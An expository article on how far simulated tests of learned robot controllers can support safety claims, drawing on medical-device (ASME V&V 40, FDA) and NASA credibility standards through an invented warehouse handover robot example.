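# Credibility standards for simulated safety tests of learned robot controllers

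## What a simulated test of a learned controller can show

A learned controller, also called a policy, is software that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Engineers train it instead of writing it by hand, and it is usually a neural network. Many times a second, it takes in numbers such as joint angles and camera measurements and outputs numbers such as target positions for the motors. Engineers do most of the training and much of the testing in a simulator, a computer model of the robot, its surroundings and its sensors. Real trials are slow and expensive, and when the robot works next to people, a bad trial can injure someone.

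*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that every simulator relies on approximations and so always differs from the real world, and that a policy that does well in simulation can be dangerous to people near the real robot. If a company has a hundred thousand simulated tests and a few hundred real ones, how much of its confidence may rest on the simulated tests depends on what it wants to conclude from them.

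### How training and testing work

Most policies of this kind come from reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which a number called the reward scores each attempt. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to control a four-legged walking robot. The network received 45 numbers describing the body's motion, the joints and the commanded velocity, and it output target angles for the robot's 12 joints. The reward went up when the simulated robot followed the command and down when it slipped, toppled or strained its motors. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusted the network to make actions that earned high rewards more likely. They simulated 8,192 copies of the robot at once for a total of 250 million time steps, which took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. At 50 time steps a second,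 a common rate for such robots, a single real robot would have to run nonstop for about 58 days to complete as many.

At each step, the simulator uses equations of physics to compute the next state from the current state (the position and speed of everything in the scene) and the policy's action. It then works out what the sensors would read. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a description of NVIDIA's widely used training framework, lists the usual parts of a simulator: physics, image rendering, models of motors and sensors, and tools for domain randomization. Domain randomization means varying the simulator's settings, such as mass or friction, between training runs so that the policy cannot depend on one exact value.

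Engineers freeze the network so that it stops changing, then run it through a set of simulated scenarios without using a real robot. Each scenario fixes the starting conditions and the course of events for one run. They record a quantity of interest from each run, which is the output that matters for the safety claim, such as the peak contact force or whether the robot fell.

### Safety cases, verification and validation

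In many hazardous industries, engineers use a safety case to argue that a system is safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), uses a defence standard's definition, under which a safety case sets out organised reasoning, and the evidence behind it, to show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The evidence can include tests, analysis, historical data and expert judgment, so simulated results can be part of it. But they must be relevant to the specific application and environment that the safety case covers.

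In an invented example, a mobile arm controlled by a policy trained in simulation hands boxes to warehouse workers. The hazard is that the arm, the gripper or the box hits or presses a worker too hard. The company assumes a limit of 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and counts every handover with a higher peak contact force as a violation. The company's safety case has to support the claim that violations occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 handovers across the robot's operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which it will work, including the boxes, the lighting and the people.

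Before a simulated handover can support that claim, someone has to check the simulator in two ways. ICCVAM's *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (2024), a webinar for a US government committee, gives both in plain words. Verification asks whether the programmers implemented the mathematical model correctly, and how large the numerical error is. Validation asks whether the result is an accurate picture of the real world. A simulator can pass the first check and fail the second, for instance by solving the equations of a perfectly rigid box without error when the real boxes are cardboard. (Robot engineers also speak of validating a policy. That is a different exercise.)

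NASA's simulation standard (2024) defines validation in terms of accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses". A simulator that is good enough for planning a robot arm's path may be useless for predicting how hard the arm hits someone. Engineers compare the simulator with a referent, which consists of real measurements or other accepted data. The domain of validation is the range of conditions over which the two agree. It can easily be smaller than the operating domain, and the simulator still produces numbers outside it. Training makes this problem worse. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, suggests that a low-fidelity simulator is roughly accurate for the kind of motion used to obtain its coefficients, while nothing in training keeps an unconstrained policy to that kind of motion. The paper adds that its tests do not prove the general point.

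Calibration, or tuning, is separate from validation. An engineer who adjusts the friction setting until the simulator matches ten recorded handovers has calibrated it, and needs new recordings to validate it.

Credibility is how far the evidence justifies trusting a simulation's results for a particular decision. A simulator is credible only for a context of use, which is the specific role the simulation plays, alongside other evidence, in answering one question.

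### Where the simulator and the robot differ

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the same controller behaves in the simulator and on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, to keep it apart from the mismatch between the two environments themselves, and write it as

G = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where π is the policy and J is the total reward it earns on average. They stress that G can be small even when the simulator is inexact, because a robust policy tolerates some mismatch. For a safety claim the formula needs two changes. The quantity of interest has to replace the reward, since a policy can earn the same average reward in both places and still hit people harder in one of them. And the sign matters. A simulator that overstates contact forces costs the company money; one that understates them can put a worker in hospital.

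Contact is a large source of the gap between simulation and reality. In the experiments of *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot handled cardboard boxes in 40 real trials per task, and the main failure was unexpected slipping. The experimenters attributed this mostly to the cardboard, which compresses and rounds at the edges while their simulator treats it as rigid, so the real grip had less friction than the simulated one. Sometimes the error is deliberate. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes an earlier set-up that gave the gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100, which made training easy but also let physically implausible grasps succeed. The experimenters tried four values and cut the coefficient to 2, the lowest at which training was stable. Stable training is little reason to trust that value in a safety test.

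Motors are another source of mismatch between simulation and reality. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays a fast magnetic table game. Policies trained with idealised motors failed immediately on the hardware. The team then recorded about 12.5 minutes of real motor behaviour, trained a small network to imitate it, and put that network into the simulator. Policies trained this way worked on the real robot without further learning. The network had to capture delay, among other things. If the simulator for the warehouse arm leaves out 40 milliseconds of delay, a hand moving at half a metre per second will travel 2 centimetres further than simulated before the arm reacts to a touch.

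A simulator also stores the exact position of every object and can pass it to the policy. A real robot has to estimate that position, and *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists camera calibration errors, changing light and blocked views as obstacles. In *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* (2026), the robot's arm and fingers hid the object from the fixed camera just as they came close to touching it. A robot doing a handover especially needs to see the box at that moment.

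A simulated test also depends on how well it models the robot's surroundings and the people in them. Naik and colleagues tested three walking policies on an indoor imitation of lunar terrain. All three did about equally well on flat ground, but one that had trained only on flat ground, without randomization, fell in nine of ten trials when walking across a slope. People are harder to model than slopes. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulated humans as mostly simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and a policy may come to depend on habits that real people lack. If the simulated warehouse worker always waits for the box, for example, the test can't show what happens when a real worker grabs it early. Researchers do use simulated humans to train robots for handovers. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) puts a simulated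 human in the training loop, and *Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025) follows simulated training with real trials involving several participants. In both, the person hands the object to the robot, the reverse of the warehouse task.

Domain randomization can narrow these gaps. On a wet vinyl sheet, Naik and colleagues saw three falls in ten trials with a policy trained at one fixed friction value and none in ten with a policy trained across a range. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if both policies were equally likely to fall, three falls in twenty trials would all occur with the same policy about one time in five. Randomization also varies only what the simulator contains. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that it does not cover contact effects that nobody modelled, and therefore calls for direct tests of real-world transfer.

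Testing a policy in the simulator used to train it is especially problematic. Training favours any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors, and a test with the same errors scores that behaviour as a success. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that in early experiments with a small four-legged robot, training produced policies that jittered the robot's feet, which moved it forward in simulation but not on the hardware.

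### Four uses of a simulated result

The least demanding use of a simulated test is to find a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) uses "falsification" to mean the search for disturbances that make a system fail, and treats it as a separate task from estimating the probability of failure. For example, if a simulated worker lets go of a box halfway through a handover and the arm swings into the worker's chest, an engineer can replay the scenario on the real robot with a dummy. If the arm hits the dummy, the simulator was useful, however crude its physics. If it doesn't, the replay has taken only an afternoon. But a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, and no evidence about failures that the simulator could not have produced.

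Comparing two controllers requires more of the simulator, though it can still be wrong about both. If it understates every contact force by 20 newtons, it will still rank the gentler policy correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error favours one controller. *The Open Ant* describes a real-robot test of ten policies, chosen from 2,304 trained in simulation to spread evenly over the range from 13 to 23 centimetres per second. Each ran for ten minutes, and all walked in the right direction. The best policy in simulation came sixth on the robot, so a buyer who trusted the simulated ranking would have passed over five that did better there. Some of the change in ranking may be noise, because each policy ran for only ten minutes.

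A safety case may also need to show that the tests covered a list of conditions. Five box weights, four handover heights and three light levels make 60 combinations, and 100,000 runs spread evenly put more than 1,600 in each. Showing that a simulated condition represents the real one is harder than counting runs. If the simulator darkens the aisle but still gives the policy the exact position of the box, the runs don't test how well the policy works in dim light. Every listed condition has to lie within the domain of validation. The list also has to include the right conditions, since a list with only flat floors would have missed the slope on which Naik and colleagues' policy kept falling.

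Estimating how often harm occurs demands the most. The rate is a sum over the kinds of handover that happen in the warehouse:

violation rate = Σ (share of handovers of kind i) × (probability of a violation in kind i)

The simulator estimates the probability of failure in each kind of scenario, but the people who choose the scenarios set how often each kind occurs, sometimes by guesswork. If workers tug at the box in one handover out of 50 but the scenarios include tugging in only one out of 500, the estimate gives tugging a tenth of its proper weight. The simulated forces also have to be accurate in absolute terms. If they are 10% too low, a real contact of 150 newtons appears as 135 and falls below the threshold for being counted. The same error might make no difference to a comparison between two policies.

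A fall rate estimated in simulation can be far too low. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on policies trained in learned simulators, which make predictions with a trained network instead of physical equations. Inside those simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The simulators had learned from 10,000 rows of recorded walking data, none of which included a fall.

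### The warehouse robot's test record

The warehouse company's staff carried out 300 real handovers with its final policy and measured no contact above 140 newtons. In the simulator, the policy completed 100,000 handovers, 20 of which were violations.

Those 20 violations are useful regardless of how accurate the simulator's physics is, because engineers can replay each one and look for its cause. If the previous version of the policy had produced 60 in the same scenarios, the company would have some reason to prefer the new one. The scenario log documents which box weights and light levels the tests included. But the claim in the safety case is about a rate, and the company would like to use the simulated rate of 0.2 violations per 1,000 handovers, against a target of fewer than 1. There were only 300 real handovers, too few for even one violation to be likely at the target rate.

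The model influence, the share of the decision that rests on the simulation rather than on other evidence, is high. The decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong, and here that outcome is an injured worker.

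## Setting the required rigour: the medical-device framework

The warehouse company wants to rely mainly on its simulator for a decision that could injure someone, so it needs good evidence that the simulator is right, and it must decide how good that evidence has to be. Makers of medical devices face the same question, because they often simulate an implant or an insulin pump before anyone tries it on a patient. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a standard for them, V&V 40, and the latest edition is *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). Other ASME standards explain how to verify and validate a model. V&V 40 is for deciding how much of that work a decision needs, as the committee explained in ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices* while drafting the standard.

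*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on the standard. It is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the United States. Neither document covers warehouse robots, but the method is worth borrowing, partly because some medical devices are automatic controllers that act directly on a human body, as the arm does.

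### From a question to a level of risk

Engineers start by writing down the question of interest, the decision or concern that the simulation will help settle. In a 2024 webinar on the guidance, FDA staff advise that the question should be about the real world, not the model, and that "is the device safe?" is too broad. Their example is whether a metal implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial load. The warehouse company can turn its safety claim into a question by asking whether violations occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 handovers across the operating domain.

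Next comes the context of use. The company has to write down what it simulates, which outputs it uses, where the main inputs come from and what other evidence it has. It could choose between two contexts:

- Context A: the simulator supplies the violation rate, and the 300 real handovers are a rough check on it.
- Context B: the simulator finds the handovers with the highest forces, engineers repeat those on the real robot with a force-measuring dummy, and the violation rate comes from real trials.

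The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Engineers place the decision on a grid with model influence along one side and decision consequence along the other. NASA uses a similar grid. The FDA's staff stress that decision consequence does not depend on the model, and recommend considering both how likely and how severe the harm is.

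For the warehouse robot, the consequence is the same in both contexts and only the influence differs. The influence is high in context A because the real trials can't correct the simulator by much. If the true violation rate were 1 in 200, five times the target, 300 real handovers would still pass without a violation about 22% of the time.

In *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (2019), Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues at the FDA applied the grid to controllers in devices that measure something in a patient, such as blood pressure, and adjust the treatment automatically. In one scenario, engineers tune a controller on a simulated patient. The simulation's influence is high because they use no other evidence, but the consequence of a mistake is low because more simulations and animal tests will follow, so the overall risk is medium. In the other scenario, engineers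 use a simulated patient to decide whether the controller is fit for a clinical study. The influence is again high, but a mistake could now injure someone, so the overall risk is high.

This distinction is almost the same as the one between training a policy and testing it. Parvinian and colleagues also point out that engineers often simplify the patient model to make design easier, and that testing the finished controller on the same simplified model may not be meaningful. Likewise, the evidence that justified using a simulator to train a policy doesn't automatically justify using it in the safety case.

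### Thirteen factors, each with its own goal

Once engineers know the model risk, they set goals for 13 credibility factors. The factors fall under verification, validation and applicability (how relevant the validation work is to the context of use). *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) lists them all, splitting some into parts for a total of 23 entries. The right-hand column below turns each factor into a question about the warehouse simulator.

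| Group | Factor | Question for the warehouse company |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Software quality assurance | Does the team track versions, changes and known bugs? |
| Code verification | Numerical code verification | Does the program reproduce problems with exact answers, such as a block sliding down a ramp? |
| Calculation verification | Discretization error | How much does the peak force change with a smaller time step? |
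| Calculation verification | Numerical solver error | How much does it change with stricter solver settings? |
| Calculation verification | Use error | Did someone type in a wrong mass or misread an output? |
| Validation: the model | Model form | Are the equations good enough, for instance a rigid box in place of cardboard? |
| Validation: the model | Model inputs | How far do uncertain values of friction, mass and delay shift the peak force? |
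| Validation: the comparator (the referent) | Test samples | How many boxes, grippers and people did the real data come from, and which ones? |
| Validation: the comparator (the referent) | Test conditions | Which speeds, heights and grips did the real tests include? |
| Validation: assessment | Equivalency of input parameters | Did the real and simulated tests start from the same conditions? |
| Validation: assessment | Output comparison | How well do the forces agree, and how carefully did anyone compare them? |
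| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities of interest | Did the team validate peak force, or something easier such as arm position? |
| Applicability | Relevance of the validation activities to the context of use | How close are the validated conditions to those in the warehouse? |

The standard sets out two to four increasing levels of rigour for each factor or part of a factor. Engineers pick a level to match the model risk, ideally before they collect any data.

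The ICCVAM slides reproduce three levels of rigour for the number of test samples: a single sample, several samples but too few to be statistically relevant, and a statistically relevant number. The company would meet the lowest level by pressing one new box against a force plate. To meet the highest, it might test 60 boxes drawn at random from the warehouse's stock, including crushed and damp ones.

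ASME's draft has four levels of rigour for output comparison. At the lowest, an engineer plots the simulated and measured forces together and compares them by eye. At the second, the engineer calculates the differences. The third level adds the uncertainty of either the simulation or the measurement, and the fourth includes both. At the fourth level, the company might report a simulated peak of 118 newtons, give or take 9, and a measured peak of 125, give or take 6. If the two errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is about 11 newtons, so uncertainty alone could explain the 7-newton gap.

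But a simulator could pass any such comparison if its predictions were vague enough. In *In silico trials*, Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021) argue that when a model's equations are in doubt, good agreement with experiment doesn't make the model credible if its uncertainty is high.

A gap of 7 newtons may also matter a great deal to the decision. Suppose that, besides the 20 simulated violations, another 90 of the 100,000 simulated handovers peaked between 130 and 140 newtons. If the simulator reads 10 newtons low in that range, all 90 are really violations. The rate is then 1.1 per 1,000, and the robot misses its target. The accuracy the company needs therefore depends on how many handovers lie close to the limit, and cannot be set by a general figure such as 5% or 10%. The ICCVAM slides include a check of this kind among the considerations for the final judgement. It compares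 the predictions and their uncertainties with the safety threshold.

After setting the goals, engineers plan the work, carry it out and judge whether the evidence is good enough for the context of use. If it isn't, they can run more tests, improve the model or give the simulation a smaller role. Finally, they document the result and their reasons.

### How much room the goals leave

Park and Lee, for example, simulated the standard bending test for a rib plate with eight screw holes. A rib plate is a metal strip that holds a broken rib together. They used the same model for two purposes. In the first, they relied on simulation alone to determine whether plates with 10 or 12 holes would be weaker. In the second, they used it to support physical tests of plates that the manufacturer had already bent to shape. They rated the decision consequence as medium in both, and the model influence as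 high in the first and medium in the second.

The simulated bending stiffness of the original plate was about 2% above the measured value. Errors for the pre-bent plates reached 7%, within the 10% limit Park and Lee had set for a supporting role. The simulation predicted changes of less than 0.2% for the longer plates, but nobody tested a real one. Park and Lee conclude that the simulation would need physical tests before it could serve as stand-alone evidence, the role they had assigned it at the start.

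They also had only four specimens of the original plate and one loading condition, so they lowered the goals for those two factors to match the evidence they had. This seems backwards, since the goals are supposed to follow from the risk. The FDA's staff accept that some factors will fall below the level of the overall risk, if the company can justify it. But when a company lowers a goal because it couldn't get the data, a reviewer should probably examine that factor first.

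V&V 40 has no formula for combining the 13 results into a credibility score. FDA staff describe the final step as an exercise in justification that is sometimes subjective. Even so, it's an improvement on having no procedure. Parvinian and colleagues reviewed published work on patient models for automatic controllers and found no clear link between a model's purpose and the rigour of its evidence. Researchers often modified an existing model and rarely checked whether it was still valid for the new use.

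### What the FDA's guidance adds

According to the FDA's staff, V&V 40 implicitly assumes that validation means a prospective, well-controlled bench test, which is a laboratory experiment that engineers plan and run to check the model. This works for some devices. For instance, engineers can measure how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner far more easily in a test rig than in a patient. For other models, a bench test is impractical, and the useful data come from animals or patients.

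The guidance of November 2023 therefore has a broader concept, credibility evidence, which means any evidence that could support the credibility of a model. The FDA sorts it into eight categories and says that their order is not a ranking:

1. Code verification results come from tests for errors in the software.
2. Model calibration evidence shows how well the model fits the data that engineers used to tune it.
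3. Bench test validation results compare the model with laboratory experiments.
4. In vivo validation results compare it with data from living animals or patients. Real handovers to real workers would be the nearest equivalent in the warehouse.
5. Population-based validation results compare a whole set of simulated individuals with a real population, without matching them one to one.
6. Emergent model behaviour is a known real effect that appears in the simulation although nobody programmed it in. An example would be a simulated worker and arm that both hesitate and then both move at once, as two people do in a doorway.
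7. Model plausibility evidence is an argument that the equations and inputs are reasonable.
8. Calculation verification and uncertainty quantification under the conditions of use give the numerical error, and the effect of uncertain inputs, in the same simulations that support the decision.

The FDA recommends at least some evidence on each of the code, numerical error, and whether the model can reproduce real-world data. For bench tests, companies can use the V&V 40 factors unchanged. For other categories of evidence, they can define their own factors and levels, with suggestions from the agency.

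The fifth category fits the warehouse's simulated workers well. The company can't build an accurate copy of each employee, but it can record how soon real workers grab the box and how hard they pull, and check that the simulated workers vary in the same way. *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling using patient-specific cardiac modeling*, a study of simulated hearts, treats this as a weaker form of validation than comparing individuals. The distributions of timing and force could both match even if the simulator doesn't reproduce the tendency of workers who grab early to pull hard.

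The guidance has nine steps. The first three establish the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk. In the next three, the company chooses its evidence, sets goals, and argues that the planned evidence will be adequate. At that point it can ask the FDA for comments before spending money on tests. In the last three, it gathers the evidence, judges its adequacy again in light of the results, and writes a credibility report. Judging adequacy early is useful even without a regulator, because it is harder to lower a goal quietly after writing down why it was necessary.

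The guidance covers only first-principles models, which engineers build from physical laws or known mechanisms, and not purely statistical or machine-learning models. A neural-network controller isn't necessarily a problem, because it is the simulator that needs the credibility evidence. But some robot simulators also contain a trained network, such as the motor model for the KlaskTron game robot. For such hybrids, the FDA advises separating the two kinds of model as far as possible, applying the guidance to the physics-based part, and talking to the agency early about the rest. Separation may be difficult in a robot simulator, because the network's output at one time step changes the contact forces, which change the network's input at the next.

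AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, told the FDA that it should judge simulations by their context and not by the type of model, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. This is partly right, because engineers can compare predicted forces with measured ones whether a model was written by hand or trained. But a trained network gives them less reason than a hand-written model does to expect a match under conditions where nobody has measured the force.

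Someone asked the FDA's staff whether a company could get a device in the highest-risk class approved on simulation alone. A reviewer answered that it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", because both influence and consequence would be near their maximum. The reviewer thought a mixture of real and simulated data would be easier.

### The simulator that replaced animal trials

The FDA had already accepted simulation alone as evidence once, for a more limited decision. People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and have to take it as a drug. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, and too much makes it dangerously low (hypoglycaemia). An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose. Developers used to test new controllers on animals before trying them on people.

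*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova that took over this role. Its equations track glucose and insulin as they move through the stomach, gut, blood and tissues. The model has 26 free parameters, including how strongly the body responds to insulin. Its developers varied these to create 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. They also simulated the delay, calibration error and noise of three commercial glucose sensors, and insulin delivery by two commercial pumps. To test a controller, a user chooses the patients, devices and meals, connects the controller, and sees how often each patient's glucose leaves the safe range.

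The developers checked the virtual patients by comparing the variation in their responses to insulin with that in real children and adults. They also reproduced glucose records from children in a clinical study and from adults in whom researchers had induced moderate hypoglycaemia.

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of these controllers. In April it allowed a clinical trial of one controller solely on the basis of simulated tests. This decision did not approve the device for sale. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large simulated population reflects the differences between people better than a small animal trial does, but they call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

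The limit turned out to be important. The underlying model came from data on 204 healthy people, as Visentin notes in a doctoral thesis on the simulator. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in closed-loop trials, in which the controller set the doses of real patients, than in the virtual patients. The developers revised the simulator in 2013 to match the observed glucose levels better. The simulator had understated how often one of the main harms occurs, even though it had been accepted after several validation exercises. Clinical trials, which were still compulsory, exposed the error.

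*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, a 2018 review, reports that nobody had used animal experiments to design these control algorithms since the FDA accepted the simulator. Developers now test learned controllers in simulation too. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) describes an insulin controller that uses deep reinforcement learning, tested on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children. The paper justifies its choice of simulator partly by citing the FDA's acceptance. But the experiments used an open-source rewrite, which includes 30 virtual patients, and by the logic of V&V 40 a rewrite needs its own code verification. The FDA also accepted the simulator for a particular role, which doesn't make every result from it credible.

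### A smaller decision for the warehouse

*Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (2024) suggests dividing large simulations into submodels and gathering evidence for each one as well as for the whole. The warehouse company could use this approach in its plan. Its simulator has at least five submodels: the arm with its motors, the box, the contact between box and body, the cameras and the worker.

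For the first three, the company can meet high goals with enough time and money. It can press 60 boxes against a force plate at a range of speeds, measure each one several times, and compare the measured and simulated peak forces, taking into account the uncertainty in each. Cameras are harder, but engineers can record real images in every aisle and compare the robot's position errors with the simulated ones.

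The plan doesn't test worker behaviour well enough. Suppose that only 12 members of staff took part in the 300 real handovers, and that all of them knew the robot well. The number of test samples for human behaviour is then much closer to 12 than to 300, and none of the 12 is a new employee in a hurry. With so few people, the company can't meet the high goal that context A requires for this factor.

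The company could switch to context B, which reduces the influence of the simulator but requires many more real handovers. To get them safely, it could follow the diabetes precedent and use the simulation to decide whether to start a supervised pilot, with the arm's speed reduced and a colleague at the stop button. A wrong answer would then be less likely to hurt anyone, which lowers the decision consequence and therefore the rigour that the simulator needs. The pilot would also supply handovers with workers who have never seen the robot. It wouldn't fully replace tests at full speed, because a slower arm produces lower forces and people may react to it differently.

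### When the policy changes, so do the conditions

Viceconti and colleagues explain applicability as a kind of distance. The closer the context of use is to the domain of validation, the more confidence the validation gives. They add a second gap, between what engineers can measure in a test and what they need to know. A hip implant shows both gaps, since engineers may measure strain in a synthetic bone on a bench but need to know how living bone will change around the implant.

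For a hip implant, the distance stays roughly the same once the design is final, because the patient's body and activities determine the loads. A robot's policy, however, determines many of its own conditions, including how fast the arm arrives, how it grips the box and which edge points at the worker. Retraining the policy can change these conditions even when the simulator stays the same.

Suppose the company validated contact forces at arm speeds of 0.1 to 0.4 metres per second, and the arm made contact at 0.3 under the old policy. The company then retrains the policy to work faster, and the arm now makes contact at 0.6. At twice the speed, the arm has four times as much kinetic energy. The simulator is now predicting impacts that nobody has compared with real ones, but the simulated violation rate will look as precise as it did for the old policy.

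Parvinian and colleagues describe the same danger in patient models. If researchers fit a model to experiments that follow one pattern, such as a set blood loss followed by a constant infusion of fluid, it may not predict the body's response to a different one. A new controller can easily produce a different pattern, and so can a retrained policy, unless engineers add a penalty or a hard limit to keep it within the validated range.

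Some of the evidence remains valid after the policy is retrained. The code verification still holds because the program still reproduces the test problems that have exact answers, but the calculation verification may not. In the study of simulated hearts, the researchers ran the same calculation for 24 patients' hearts, dividing each heart into small elements of about the same size. The numerical error in the simulated electrocardiogram ranged from 1.7% to 10.9%, depending on the patient, so the error measured for one heart could have been a poor estimate of the error for another. Likewise, a time step short enough for gentle contacts may be too long for the harder impacts of a retrained policy.

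The company can partly address this by logging the speeds, grips and contact points that each new policy produces, and by testing the real robot wherever they fall outside the validated range. V&V 40 already includes the relevance of the validation activities to the context of use as a credibility factor, which covers this comparison. But engineers have to decide how far outside the range is too far, and checking one input at a time can miss new combinations. If the company tested dry boxes at 0.4 metres per second and damp ones only at 0.1, a policy that swings damp boxes at 0.4 would pass separate checks on speed and dampness, even though the company has not measured what happens when a damp box hits a person at that speed.

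## Grading the evidence: NASA's standard and aircraft certification

When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers assessed the damage using Crater, a computer model that predicts how deeply debris cuts into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that the tests behind Crater had used pieces hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the model had overstated the damage in those tests. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

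The engineers had used a model far outside its domain of validation, as the warehouse company would if it trusted simulated impacts at a speed it had never tested. In 2004 a review of the accident's agency-wide lessons called for action on models. NASA responded with a standard, NASA-STD-7009, which it issued in interim form in 2006 and in full in 2008. The current version, revision B, dates from March 2024. The standard applies to any kind of simulation and is meant to make sure that a manager who relies on a simulated result also learns how far to trust it. ASME later adapted several of its ideas for V&V 40.

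According to the handbook that accompanies the standard (NASA, 2026), the agency depends on models more than most industries do because it often builds one-of-a-kind systems and can seldom test them where they will operate. A maker of commercial aircraft can reduce the risk with many hours of test flights. The warehouse company is more like the aircraft maker because it could carry out another thousand real handovers next month, so it has less justification than NASA for relying on a simulator.

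### Influence and consequence

NASA's grid of influence and consequence has five levels on each side, and it determines how strictly a project should follow the standard.

| Influence | I: Negligible | II: Minor (first aid) | III: Moderate (minor injury) | IV: Significant (severe injury) | V: Catastrophic (permanent disability or death) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | green | yellow | red | red | red |
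| 4: Significant | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| 3: Moderate | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| 2: Minor | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| 1: Negligible | green | green | green | green | yellow |

A project in the red zone is a clear candidate for following the whole standard. For a project in the yellow zone, the managers and NASA's engineering authority decide whether to follow it. A project in the green zone has no critical reason to follow it.

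Suppose the warehouse company decides that the worst plausible outcome is a severe injury. If it has only the simulator, the simulator's influence is "controlling" and the decision is in the red zone. If it also has limited real trials of its own robot and ample data from similar robots in similar places, the influence drops to "moderate" and the decision is in the yellow zone. The 300 real handovers could serve as the limited trials, and the arm's manufacturer might supply records of 50,000 handovers at other warehouses.

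A company can also reach "moderate" influence, and so could leave the red zone, without any real handover trials of its own robot if it has ample data from similar robots and credible results from another simulation. But that would not be enough if the company has underestimated the consequence. A box corner that hits an eye can blind someone, and in the matrix's column for permanent disability, "moderate" influence is still red.

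NASA does not quantify "limited", "some" and "ample" data. More importantly, its table defines influence by the kinds of data a project has, not by whether the data cover the operating domain. The 300 handovers would get the same entry whether the company ran them with 12 experienced employees in a bright aisle or with 150 people on every shift. By the reasoning of the previous section, the simulator's influence on the violation rate is still high, which seems the better judgement for a claim about a rare event.

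NASA considers coverage only later, when the project grades its evidence in detail, and managers may skip some of that grading in the yellow zone. A company could therefore earn a yellow rating and use it to avoid the check that would have shown that its trials were unrepresentative.

### Eleven factors and five levels

Revision B splits the detailed grading into two assessments. The capability assessment has five factors and takes place by the time the developers release the simulator. The results assessment has six and takes place after someone has used the simulator for a particular analysis. The split is useful when one organisation builds a simulator and another uses it, as with most robot simulators. NASA warns that teams sometimes give too little attention to the quality of a package they bought.

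Each factor gets a level from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, for the best available. Each level requires meeting all of its conditions, so a project that meets three of the four conditions for level 3 gets a 2 or lower on that factor.

The table below shows the warehouse simulator's grades, assuming that the company has finished its force-plate tests with 60 boxes and that the tests went well.

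| Factor | What it covers | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Capability* | | | |
| Data pedigree | Origin of the data used to build the simulator | 1 | Nobody has estimated the uncertainty in the workers' reaction times |
| Verification | Correct code and small numerical errors | 3 | The team tested the whole simulator rigorously, and all important errors are within limits |
| Validation | Agreement with the referent | 2 | Forces agree, but 12 experienced workers don't represent the operating domain |
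| Technical review of development | Who examined the simulator | 2 | Colleagues held a formal internal review |
| Process and product management in development | Control of versions, roles and changes | 3 | The team follows a formal process and records its compliance |
| *Results* | | | |
| Use assessment | Match with the simulator's permitted and earlier uses | 1 | Nobody has used it for a safety claim before |
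| Input pedigree | Origin of the data fed into these runs | 1 | A supervisor estimated how often workers tug at the box |
| Uncertainty characterization | Sources of uncertainty and their effect on the result | 2 | Most sources have numbers, but the team has only partly worked out their effect on the violation rate |
| Results robustness | Sensitivity of the result to each setting | 2 | The team varied 6 of 40 settings |
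| Technical review of use | Who examined the analysis | 2 | Colleagues held a formal internal review |
| Process and product management in use | Control of the analysis | 3 | The team follows a formal process and records its compliance |

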